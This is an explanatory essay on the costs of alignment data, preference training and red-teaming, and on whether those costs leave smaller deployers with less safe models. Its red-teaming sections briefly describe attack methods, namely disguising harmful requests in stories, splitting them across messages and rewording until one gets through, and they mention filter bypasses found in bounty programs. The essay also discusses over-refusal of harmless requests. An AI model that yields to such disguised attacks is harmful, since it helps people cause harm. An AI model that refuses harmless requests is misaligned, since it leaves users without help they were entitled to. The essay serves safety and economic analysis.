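# Does the cost of alignment data leave smaller deployers with less safe AI models?

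## What safety work a deployer has to pay for

Aligning a language model means getting it to behave as its makers intend, by following instructions, refusing to help with serious harm, and continuing to do both when a user tries to persuade it otherwise. This requires alignment data, the examples, judgments and test results that developers use to train a model and check its behaviour. People produce some of this data and other models produce the rest, and both cost money. Deployers may have to pay for it. A deployer is anyone who puts an AI model into use, from a company that trains its own models to a town council that rents one for its website.

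The cost of alignment data could leave smaller deployers with less safe models if it leads them to buy less data and buying less makes their models less safe. But the data may be cheap, if models can supply judgments that people used to supply or if somebody has already published a good dataset. A small deployer may also have little to buy, because it starts from a model whose maker has already done most of the safety work. And a larger budget may not produce a safer model, since a rich developer can spend its money on other things and a modest dataset may provide most of the safety benefit of a large one.

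If small deployers do end up with less safe models, price is only one possible reason. A deployer may be unable to afford safety work, may lack the skill to use what is cheap or free, or may have too little reason to do the work because the harm falls on other people. A subsidy would help a deployer that cannot pay, but would do little for one with no staff who can interpret test results.

### How developers make a model safe

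A language model starts out as a base model, trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. It does not reliably answer questions or decline those it should not answer. Developers begin with instruction training, in which they train the model on prompts paired with good answers so that it produces similar ones.

The next step is preference training, in which a judge compares two or more answers to the same prompt and records which is better. Developers use these records, called preference data, to push the model towards the kind of answer the judge preferred. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use this method because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. In one of the book's examples, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with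 the letter g. The preferred answer opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow". The rejected one opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", which reads well but breaks the rule.

That pair cost almost nothing, because Lambert got both poems by prompting a model twice, once with the rule about the letter g and once without it. Safety judgments are seldom that easy to get. A judge has to decide whether an answer about a drug overdose is careful or merely evasive, and the judge is either a paid person or another model (in which case the result is AI feedback). Preference data also works best when it is on-policy, meaning that the judged answers came from the model being trained or a closely related one. A deployer that switches to a different family of models therefore loses part of the value of the data it bought.

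Then people or programs red-team the model. They try to make it produce harmful or unwanted output, for instance by wrapping a dangerous request in a story or spreading it over several innocent-looking messages. Each success exposes a fault, and developers use these faults to write examples for safety fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of safe behaviour. For example, a user might complain that the neighbour's dog barks all night and ask how much antifreeze would kill it. The training answer would decline to give a dose, take the lost sleep seriously and explain how to make a noise complaint. A good dataset would also contain a similar question from an owner whose dog has just licked antifreeze off the garage floor. That answer would say that even a little is an emergency and tell the owner to ring a vet at once. After this fine-tuning, developers red-team the model again.

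The last layer is screening messages while the model is in use. A separate guard model checks what users send, what the main model sends back, or both. Unlike the training steps, screening costs money for every message.

### Two ways of being wrong

The antifreeze examples show why no single number can describe how safe a model is. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests, often disguised, that the model answers. If it answers 30 out of 200, the rate is 15%. The matching measure is the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses because they look harmful, out of all the harmless-but-suspicious requests tested. If it refuses 40 out of 200, the rate is 20%. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of 0% but would be useless to everyone, including the dog owner. Anyone can cheaply block every message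 that contains the word "poison", but teaching a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones is expensive. A low attack success rate therefore means little without the over-refusal rate, whether the developer is poor or rich.

Attack success rates also depend heavily on how hard the testers try. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts gets through about 40% of the time. Small tests can also make a model look safer than it is. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who build software on top of existing models. One described picking some questions at random and seeing whether the answers looked safe. A developer who tries 20 random questions and sees no failures still cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a true failure rate of nearly 14%.

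### What comes with the model and what does not

How much of this work a deployer has to do depends mostly on how it gets its model.

Many deployers rent a model, sending text to the maker's servers through an API (application programming interface) and paying by the amount of text. A renter inherits the results of the maker's instruction training, preference training, red-teaming and safety fine-tuning, as well as any screening on the maker's servers and any later repairs. Only the deployer can write the standing instructions for its own product, test the product on the requests its own users will make, add filters where the subject calls for them, and monitor the product after launch. Fourteen of the 16 developers whom Gao and colleagues interviewed said they tested their models for safety in some way, and seven filtered inputs or outputs. Eight said they relied on the companies that supply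 models to have followed safe practice.

Other deployers start with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and fine-tune it for their own purposes. The model comes with the behaviour its maker trained into it, but it does not run on the maker's servers, so the deployer has to handle screening, monitoring and updates. The deployer also has to retest the model, because customising it can weaken its safety. Makers of open-weight models rarely publish the training data, so deployers cannot see some of the choices that shaped the model. For this reason, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) lists rigorous evaluation among the up-front costs of adopting one. A deployer that runs such a model unchanged avoids the risk from customising but still has to do its own screening and monitoring.

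Very few deployers train a model from scratch. Those that do inherit no safety training from existing weights, so they have to pay for all the steps above, though they can use published datasets and methods. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a model from scratch on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

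Three deployers serve as test cases from here on. The first is a startup with perhaps 10,000 users, selling a product built on a model it most likely rents. The second is an organisation that fine-tunes an open-weight model and runs the result itself. The third is a public body, such as a health service or ministry, which cannot choose its users and could plausibly take any of the routes.

### How common the open-weight route has become

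Deployers who fine-tune models would have been marginal a few years ago. It is harder to say how marginal they are in 2026, because the surveys count different things. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* covers 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to applications in May 2026. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that routes developers' requests to many different models. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of the text processed on that gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026.

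Yet Kulp, writing that same August, found open-weight models "far from the norm" in large businesses outside some niches. Both findings can be true, because a few heavy users can account for much of the total traffic. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29% of the text on the Vercel gateway in June, but only about one in eight enterprise customers had such a model in production.

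Open models' share is lower still when measured by spending. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on business AI from a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, puts open models at 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier, and at 4% of spending. Price alone can explain that gap. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the Menlo report, open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens (the fragments of text that suppliers charge for) and closed ones about $0.70. At those prices, 19% of usage comes to roughly 4% of spending.

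Two US House committee chairmen met the same difficulty. In a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, published on 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they conclude that American companies already use these models widely and that much of the use is hard to track. They attribute adoption to cost, ease of customising and performance close to the best. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names the three companies they examined: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything, so their use would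 not show up in those developers' sales. Three cases, chosen by chairmen who were looking for a security problem, can't show how common the practice is, but they do show that it reaches products used by a very large number of people.

None of the three is a small deployer, either. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, told Kulp that interest in open models comes mainly from heavily regulated industries that want to keep data on their own machines, and from businesses with enough traffic that the cost of each request has started to matter. So small organisations and those that fine-tune open-weight models are overlapping groups at best. Far fewer organisations fine-tune models than use them, too. 观察者网 reports Menlo figures showing that the share of AI developers who train models further rose from 6% to 10% in a year, and that 91% of those who do it rely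 on outside partners, so most of them buy in some of the skill.

VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) presents a September survey of organisations with at least 100 employees. Of those that answered the question, 27% could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, so they did not know which safety work they were responsible for.

### Why size matters to the price

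Most of the work described above has to happen once per model, however many people then use it. Economists call this a fixed cost. Write F for the fixed cost of making a model safe, n for the number of users, and v for the safety cost that each extra user brings, which is mainly screening. Then

$$\text{average safety cost per user} = \frac{F}{n} + v$$

Lambert puts a "smaller" contract for human preference data, delivered in batches over about six weeks, at about $500,000. If F is that amount, the fixed cost per user is $50 for the startup with 10,000 users and half a cent for a company with 100 million. The startup would need 500,000 users to bring it down to a dollar.

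This is the best argument for the chain of claims, but it is easy to overrate because it assumes that the startup has to buy the same F as the giant. A deployer that rents a model doesn't have to, since the maker spreads its own fixed cost over all its customers and recovers a small part of it in the price of each request. A deployer can also choose a smaller F. According to Lambert, many teams new to preference training skip human data altogether and use AI feedback or ready-made tools. A hospital system might not notice a $50 charge, though a free app could not afford it. However, a deployer may have to pay again when it changes models, because its preference data loses value.

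The formula also helps separate the three explanations. Whether a deployer can afford safety depends on F and its available cash, regardless of the cost per user. Its skill determines what it gets for F. A team new to human preference data can pay the full amount and get little for it. Lambert describes such teams reaching the last weeks of a contract with no clear gain on their tests, and having to keep collecting judgments of answers from models they do not trust.

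Gao and colleagues also surveyed 86 developers about a list of obstacles, and 74% agreed that a shortage of money and time was a problem, compared with 83% for a shortage of staff and 86% for a gap in technical knowledge. The largest difference is about ten people, so the ranking is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that money is the main obstacle. SlashData's figures suggest something similar about getting models into production. Among professional developers who use closed models, 54% at small businesses have them in production and 73% at large enterprises do. For open models, the shares are much closer, at 53% and 57%. SlashData infers that money alone can't overcome whatever holds open models back. But putting a model into production is different from making it safe, and large companies may just prefer to rent models.

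Of the explanations, a lack of incentive to pay is the hardest to detect in a survey. The list of eleven obstacles that Gao and colleagues used did not include it, and few developers would volunteer it. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore safety and security for a lower initial cost. He offered no figures, but a deployer that weighs F only against its own losses, and not those of its users and of strangers, will buy too little safety even when it has the money.

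## What preference data costs

Lambert's $500,000 contract buys human judgments, but a model can supply judgments for a hundredth of the price or less. So the cost of preference data for a small deployer depends mostly on how well model judgments can replace human ones.

### Buying human judgments

A developer that wants human judgments usually goes to a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators. Lambert describes this as a business that depends on connections. Vendors can manage only a limited number of annotators at once, so they favour customers with large budgets and new customers who are famous or may spend heavily later. They often discount the first batches of data to get customers to keep buying. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, which a small company will find harder to do.

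The buyer and vendor then agree on written instructions, which can be very detailed. Agreeing on them is much of the difficulty with safety data, because they have to tell annotators how to treat the many questions like the one about antifreeze and the neighbour's dog. Annotators often rate how much better one answer is than the other on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers generally reduce the rating to "better" or "worse" before training.

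The data arrives in weekly batches. In Lambert's six-week example, the buyer spends the first weeks on calibration, training on each batch, identifying problems and asking for changes. It expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, and hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. Its training code and tests must be running before the first batch arrives, and it cannot easily postpone delivery because vendors schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead. Lambert thinks that large developers probably waste millions of dollars on data that never reaches a finished model, and that few organisations have the staff and expertise to make full use of the data they buy. Besides the $500,000, then, a buyer needs a team that can train a model every week.

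### Why the data goes stale

The training method helps explain why preference data works best when it is on-policy. In direct preference optimisation, a widely used method, training on a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ increases the quantity

$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability before this stage began. Raising $\Delta$ favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to where each started. If some other model wrote both answers, both probabilities may be tiny from the outset, and training then spends much of its effort on answers that this model would hardly ever have given.

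Preference data collected on a model's own answers becomes less useful as the model changes. Suppose annotators compared a reply that gives a dose of antifreeze with a reply that refuses. Once the model has learned to refuse every time, more pairs of this kind teach it little. It now needs comparisons between a curt refusal and one that also explains how to make a noise complaint, which nobody has collected yet. Lambert admits that the need for on-policy data, meaning data based on the current model's answers, is not well documented. Part of the case for it is that developers who describe their methods keep collecting data in rounds. Meta, for example, gathered preference data for Llama 2, its open-weight model of 2023, in 14 stages.

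### What one judgment costs

Published prices for a single human judgment run from ten cents to twenty dollars. Much of that range comes from what each price includes.

Lambert's *The state of post-training in 2025*, published that January in his own newsletter, Interconnects, puts human preference data at roughly $5 to $20 per judgment and AI feedback at less than one cent. He does not break down the human figure, but it presumably includes the vendor's margin as well as the annotator's pay, since he writes about buying from vendors.

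*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest price for human annotation, an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Fewer than 20 annotators checked pairs that others had already published, so the estimate excludes the cost of writing prompts and generating answers. Some of the paper's authors also annotated without pay. The team checked 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, so 100,000 pairs would take 33 to 50 weeks at that pace.

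*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses a replication cost between these figures, $1.30 per conversation, meaning what a buyer would plausibly pay to have similar data made again. The paper took an earlier project that spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers and divided that amount by the number of conversations collected. The result covers only labour and is at the low end of the paper's own range. The crowdworkers were also trying to make a model misbehave, which is a different job from comparing two answers.

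The cost of a judgment also depends on how long it takes and who makes it. Liu's annotators took from ten seconds to five minutes per pair. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the annotation business, puts pay on one large vendor's platform at around $30 an hour, so a ten-second judgment costs 8 cents in wages and a five-minute one $2.50. Specialists cost far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. At that rate, five minutes of an attorney's time costs $33. Safety data requires both generalists and specialists, because anyone can see that a reply gives out a lethal dose, but it may take a clinician to tell whether advice about an overdose is sound.

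AI judgments are cheap even when each pair is judged many times. Banerjee and colleagues paid 1.02 cents per pair for helpfulness data and 1.94 cents for summarisation data, at commercial rates for open-weight models. That price includes generating the conversation and both answers, but judging accounted for more than 98% of it, because they asked the judge about each pair 32 times and took the majority vote. Each vote cost between 0.03 and 0.06 cents.

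Llama 2 shows how much depends on which price applies. Lambert counts 1.4 million preference pairs in its training.

| Price per judgment | What the price covers | Cost of 1.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 to $20, human (Interconnects) | Rough going rate in January 2025, not itemised | $7 million to $28 million |
| $1.30, human (Banerjee and colleagues) | Crowdworkers' labour only | $1.8 million |
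| $0.10 to $0.70, human (Liu and colleagues) | Checking pairs that already exist, with some unpaid help | $140,000 to $980,000 |
| 1 to 2 cents, AI (Banerjee and colleagues) | Writing the pair and 32 votes on it | $14,000 to $27,000 |
| Under 1 cent, AI (Interconnects) | AI feedback, not itemised | Under $14,000 |

Lambert estimates that all of Llama 2's training after the base model, including staff, data and safety work, cost $10 million to $20 million. At $20 a judgment, the preference data alone would have cost more than that, so if both figures are right, Meta must have paid an average well below the top of the range. Both are rough estimates by the same person, so their overlap is weak confirmation. Meta also could not easily have used AI feedback, shown in the bottom rows of the table, in 2023. In Lambert's experience, AI feedback only became good enough for this purpose with models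 of the class of GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year.

His other estimates suggest that judgments are often not the largest expense. Llama 3.1, a year later, used a similar amount of preference data but cost more than $50 million, with a team of about 200 people. Tülu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, used no purchased human data and still cost over $1 million, by Interconnects' estimate. A small deployer won't need a project on that scale, but even if it gets its judgments almost free, it still has to pay people who know how to use them.

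### What the same money buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared what a small deployer gets from spending a fixed sum on human preference data or on synthetic data, which models write and judge. They trained three open base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on $100, $200, $300, $400 or $1,000 worth of each kind of data. For human data they added a tier of $13,000, which buys 10,000 examples at $1.30 each. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied direct preference optimisation. Another AI judge compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's answer.

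Most of the helpfulness gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Llama and Qwen then levelled off. Olmo got worse at $1,000, where its win rate fell from 88% to 79% and its responses broke off mid-sentence more often. Banerjee and colleagues think the quality of the data limits the gains, since a single small model wrote every example and a single judge labelled it, whatever the budget.

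Human data showed the opposite pattern. Budgets of up to $1,000 bought between 76 and 769 examples, and models trained on HelpSteer3, the best of the human helpfulness datasets, barely changed. At $13,000, they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. Banerjee and colleagues describe the extra budget as roughly a hundredfold in one place and more than tenfold in another. The $13,000 is 33 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which synthetic data already did well. They tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data could have caught up at any point in that range.

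On summarising, human data never caught up with synthetic data. It made Qwen worse at first. The untrained model won 41% of comparisons, but $300 worth of human examples brought that down to 20%, and it took about $7,800 worth to get back to 41%. Splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data didn't help either. Llama's win rate on summaries was 72% with the best synthetic data, 59% with the best human data, and between 52% and 56% with the mixtures.

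Human data also varied widely in quality. One widely used dataset uses the scores that Reddit users gave each other's comments as a measure of preference. Training on it made all three models less helpful, even after the usual cleaning. A deployer that picks the wrong human dataset can therefore spend money and end up with a worse model.

The comparison depends on the price of $1.30 per human example, which Banerjee and colleagues varied only between $1.00 and $1.60. At Lambert's $5 to $20, the same 10,000 human examples would cost $50,000 to $200,000, and synthetic data would compare even better. At Liu's lowest price of ten cents, they would cost $1,000, and human data would match or beat synthetic data on helpfulness for two of the three models. Vendors are unlikely to offer that price for new pairs, but a deployer that only needs existing pairs checked could pay close to that.

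None of these results measure safety. The test prompts were requests for help and for summaries, and the study reports neither an attack success rate nor an over-refusal rate. It gives fairly good evidence that $400 makes a small model pleasant to use, but it doesn't show whether $400 would teach the same model to tell the poisoner from the worried dog owner. Gains on that task could level off at a lower or higher budget. The budgets also leave out the computing cost of training and the salaries of the people who ran it.

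The scoring also deserves some caution. Two of the authors checked the AI judge by hand on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time. That is respectable, but a model trained on one AI's preferences and graded by another AI may score higher because the two AIs share preferences. A shared preference for long answers would be the most obvious cause, though the models trained on synthetic data gave shorter answers.

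### What AI feedback loses

Asking a judge 32 times removes random error but not systematic error. The judge in this study was consistent, voting with its own majority about 90% of the time. But if it fails to recognise a disguised request for a poison, it will probably fail on most of the 32 votes. Its instructions for the helpfulness data were to choose the more helpful and honest answer, and did not mention harm. A deployer making safety data would need different instructions, and the judge could still label only the harms it notices.

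Liu and colleagues measured how much human checking of preference data improves reward models, which score answers so that a developer can run preference training without asking a judge every time. Adding public preference pairs that only AI judges had filtered raised a decent reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise. When people filtered the pairs, the gain was 2.3 points. When the AI judges could see similar examples that people had already labelled, the score was 0.9 points higher than with AI filtering alone.

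This result need not contradict Banerjee's, because Banerjee and colleagues trained raw base models, which had almost everything to learn, while Liu and colleagues tried to improve a model that was already good. Both results fit a pattern in which AI feedback produces most of the early gains and then stops helping. In a separate test, human annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, while those who also had AI-written notes on what to look for, a search engine and strict rules for using AI tools added 3.2. Most of the gain came from the procedure, which takes skill to design.

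On pairs with a fairly clear right answer, AI judges working alone matched the project's human labels 75% of the time, compared with 81% for people without AI tools. On subjective pairs, the figures were 63% and 76%, where random guessing would get 50%. The people who made the labels had AI tools and detailed guidelines, which puts anyone who worked without them at somewhat of a disadvantage in this comparison. Still, the gap between people and AI judges was about twice as wide on subjective pairs, and deciding whether a reply is careful or merely evasive is often subjective.

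A mixed approach need not be prohibitively expensive. Liu and colleagues sketch a $50,000 budget for 50,000 human-checked pairs at 50 cents each, 500,000 AI labels at 5 cents and several million automatic checks at 1 cent. The human-checked pairs and AI labels alone would use up that budget. Three million automatic checks would bring the total to $80,000, about a sixth of Lambert's smaller contract, for data meant to match the best open reward model at the time. Liu and colleagues report only average scores for these comparisons between human and AI labels, so the effect on safety alone remains unknown.

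AI feedback also makes a deployer dependent on whoever built the judge. The judge's verdicts reflect its maker's views on what to refuse, and a deployer that trains on them adopts those views without having chosen them. Its model also inherits the judge's limits, which spending more on the same judge won't remove. This helps small deployers in one respect, because a rich company using the same judge would meet the same limits, but the rich company can then hire people to get past them.

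OpenAI's terms of service also restrict the use of its models' output to train competing models. According to Interconnects, by the start of 2025 researchers had largely stopped worrying about this and commonly trained on the output of stronger models. A startup with a product to sell has more to lose from a dispute than a university group. It can avoid the problem by using an open-weight judge with a permissive licence, as Banerjee and colleagues did with Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B. They plan to release their synthetic data for non-commercial use only, because they built the prompts from a collection of invented personas that carries the same restriction. A startup could rerun the method with its own personas. The 105,000 helpfulness pairs cost $1,068 to make, or about 11 cents for each of 10,000 users.

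### Who still pays for human data

The market for human data has grown very fast, even though AI feedback is so cheap. Mercor, a three-year-old company that hires experts to teach and grade models, had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. Makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, paid about 91% of it, and all other customers together paid about $55 million.

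Gross revenue means everything customers pay, as SiliconANGLE (2025) explained of Mercor's earlier figures, and experts receive much of it. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, puts the experts' share at about two thirds. If that share held for the attorney paid $400 an hour, the customer would pay about $600 an hour. While seeking investors, Mercor forecast that startups and large companies outside AI would bring in more revenue than model makers by 2028.

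The big laboratories themselves spend on a similar scale. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimated that each leading laboratory spent roughly $1 billion a year on annotation. But Palazzolo, also of The Information, notes that customers have cut back at times, and that the Australian vendor Appen has turned increasingly to Chinese model builders.

Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The figure is third-hand, since two entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes and said they had it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). It is also hard to reconcile with Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), which puts China's whole budget for high-end training data at 1 to 2 billion yuan, or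 at most about $300 million. The two figures may count different things, since the Forbes figure covers all kinds of data labelling.

Public figures don't show how much of this money is spent on safety. Mercor's reported revenue is broken down by type of customer, not by purpose, and Hovde's estimate and the Forbes figure are single totals. Lambert's figure for Llama 2 includes safety but doesn't separate it from other spending. The individual purchases that are known mostly seem to be for capability, meaning what a model can do. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* describes expert data as a core determinant of growth in capabilities. Tencent wanted data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. EconoTimes describes Mercor's own showcase, a set of 1,928 expert-made tasks that raised a Qwen model's score on a separate test from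 16% to 27%. The billions that large laboratories spend on human data therefore don't measure how much more they spend on safety than small deployers do.

The same caution applies to the claim that human data now costs more than computing power. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up the 2024 revenue of the main labelling companies and got about 3.1 times the computing cost of training that year's leading models. Their computing figure covers only the final training runs and leaves out experiments and the cost of building data centres, while the revenue covers labelling for any purpose. They also cite SkyRL-SQL, a model for database queries that took $360 of computing to train and, by their estimate, $60,000 of human annotation. That estimate assumes $100 for each of 600 examples. Even if $100 is far too high, almost any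 human data would cost a small deployer more than computing, because training a small model costs so little.

Chinese prices show that the most expensive data is now very different from simple comparisons. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a real user's behavior, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of office work. Large buyers have begun to test what a vendor's data adds by training a model with and without it, and they blacklist vendors whose data is messy.

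Buyers have reason to check the data. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed down a chain of subcontractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. Annotators labelled the first 5% of the data carefully and filled the other 95% with padding, so a buyer that inspected only the first batch would have found nothing wrong. A startup that spends its whole budget on one dataset, and has nobody who can compare models trained with and without it, would learn about the problem from its users.

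## What red-teaming and safety testing cost

A deployer that tests its model can find faults before its users do. Most of the cost of testing is people's time. A computer can send a model 10,000 test requests for a few dollars, but people have to decide what to ask, judge whether the answers were harmful and fix whatever went wrong.

### A costed exercise

The most detailed public estimate of that time is in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator. Ofcom found that no firm publishes the full cost of its own exercises, so it estimated the cost of a hypothetical one. In this example, the operator of a large social media service used mostly by children wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images, and needs to know whether the chatbot will produce content that encourages eating disorders.

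Ofcom divides the work into four stages. In the planning stage, the service assembles a team of an AI specialist, a specialist in eating disorders and child safety, and ten technologists. The team agrees on what counts as harmful and invents typical users, such as a child who asks about exercise and a child who is already ill. In the testing stage, the team writes prompts by hand and uses a language model to vary them until it has 10,000. In the analysis stage, automated classifiers sort the answers, and the team calculates an attack success rate for each kind of content. In Ofcom's example, the images turn out worse than the text. In the final stage, the service responds to the results by adding filters, and it delays the launch until they are in place.

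| Work, in person-days | AI specialist | Harm specialist | Technologists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 18 | 18 | 7 | 43 |
| Running the tests | 5 | 0 | 50 | 55 |
| Analysing the answers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Writing the report | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 38 | 33 | 72 | 143 |

Ofcom doesn't give a daily rate, but suppliers do. On the Digital Marketplace, the UK government's catalogue of services for public bodies, Faculty offers AI safety work, including red-teaming, at £700 to £3,000 a day. At those rates, 143 days would cost between £100,000 and £429,000. Razorthorn lists AI security testing there at £950 to £1,250 a day, or £136,000 to £179,000 for 143 days. A company that used its own staff would pay much less. An employee who costs £66,000 a year and works 220 days costs £300 a day, so the same work would cost about £43,000.

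All these sums are for one kind of harm in one chatbot. They exclude computing and the cost of fixing what the team finds, which Ofcom thought would vary too much to estimate. Ofcom thought the exercise would need at least four high-end graphics processors. It said most services could borrow these from other work, but accepted that some smaller companies could not.

A small deployer would not need to copy this exercise. Ten technologists running tests for a week account for more than a third of the time, and a text-only chatbot tested with a few hundred prompts could do without them. Ofcom believes that most firms, even small ones with limited resources, can run a useful version within their budget. The smallest version it mentions has one person looking at a handful of harms. But Ofcom gave no cost for a smaller version, and it ended by asking readers what it is reasonable to expect of smaller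 services, how much they already red-team, and whether its estimate resembles real exercises.

Statistics give part of the answer to how small a useful test can be. If a deployer draws $n$ test requests at random from the kind it cares about and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 20 clean answers, the upper limit on the failure rate is nearly 14%. It falls to 1% with 300 and to 0.1% with 3,000. At two minutes an answer, reading 300 takes ten hours and reading 3,000 takes 100. A startup can manage the 300-answer test, but the result is a better guide to ordinary users than to attackers, because attackers do not choose their requests at random.

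### What people charge to attack a model

Crowdworkers are the cheapest red-teamers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's early models to misbehave. Most of them earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Their pay came to at least $60,000, or about $1.54 per attempt, and Banerjee and colleagues derived their price for human data from this total. Engineers' time and computing raised the full cost at least tenfold, to $600,000 or more.

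The crowdworkers' output was also uneven. About 50 people made 80% of the attempts, and some reused a single template to earn money faster. Reviewers who read a sample of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Their agreement was 0.32 on five-point ratings and 0.49 on yes-or-no ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to tell if a model's instructions for making a drug were dangerous.

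Experts can judge such answers, but they cost more. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI had 50 specialists test it for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently for about $100 an hour, according to Ofcom. That comes to between $50,000 and $200,000 in fees.

A company can also offer a bounty and pay only for success. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a version of Anthropic's Claude guarded by extra screening. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal method, one that would reliably get detailed answers to forbidden questions about weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours without finding one. Paying them $100 an hour would have cost about $470,000.

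Bounties look attractive for a small deployer because they move most of the risk onto the attackers. But an unknown startup will struggle to interest hundreds of skilled people, and its staff must sort the real reports from the rest. More encouragingly, a member of Snap's safety team told Ofcom that many of the hackers in its bounty program for AI features knew little about AI and got past the filters through creativity and persistence, which a startup's existing staff may also have.

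Public contracts show what outside assessments cost, although most with published prices come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the most capable models. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's register of contracts, records £459,875 to Pattern Labs for nine months of research on safeguards, including sets of requests that a model should refuse. At £1,000 a day, that would pay for two or three people full time. A Contracts Finder (2024) notice from a month later records £298,630 to Faculty for mapping the safeguards of selected closed systems until March 2025. An amended Contracts Finder (2024) notice lists two values, £107,167 and £160,750, for a shorter red-teaming job with human experts in early 2024.

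The contracts signed in 2025 cover a wider range. The notice *LLM Benchmarking (Chem)* on Find a Tender, the register for larger contracts, shows that Deloitte won £950,000 to test language models on chemistry. The same register lists the institute's search for a partner to help evaluate cyber and autonomous abilities at up to £5 million. It also records £63,543 to the French organisation SaferAI for reviewing the institute's methods of assessing risk, which involved no model testing.

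For a startup with a customer-service chatbot, the catalogue's day rates are a better guide to cost than these contracts, which pay for new research or for knowledge of chemistry and hacking that few people have. Ten days of outside help at Faculty's rates would cost £7,000 to £30,000, compared with about £3,000 for the startup's own staff.

### What a computer can check

Published prices for an automated safety run are hard to find, but we can estimate the cost from the prices of model text and AI judgments. Suppose a deployer sends 10,000 requests, each using 1,000 tokens including the answer. The text costs $1.30 to $7 at the average prices 观察者网 gives, which are 13 cents per million tokens for open models and 70 cents for closed ones. An AI judge adds $3 to $6, at the 0.03 to 0.06 cents per verdict that Banerjee and colleagues paid. The whole run costs about $4 to $13, and the judge accounts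 for 30% to 82% of that.

This figure is rough, because the strongest models cost many times the average and a program that keeps rewording each request until one version works will use far more text. But even at a hundred times these prices, the run would cost at most $1,300, about as much as one or two days of a consultant's time.

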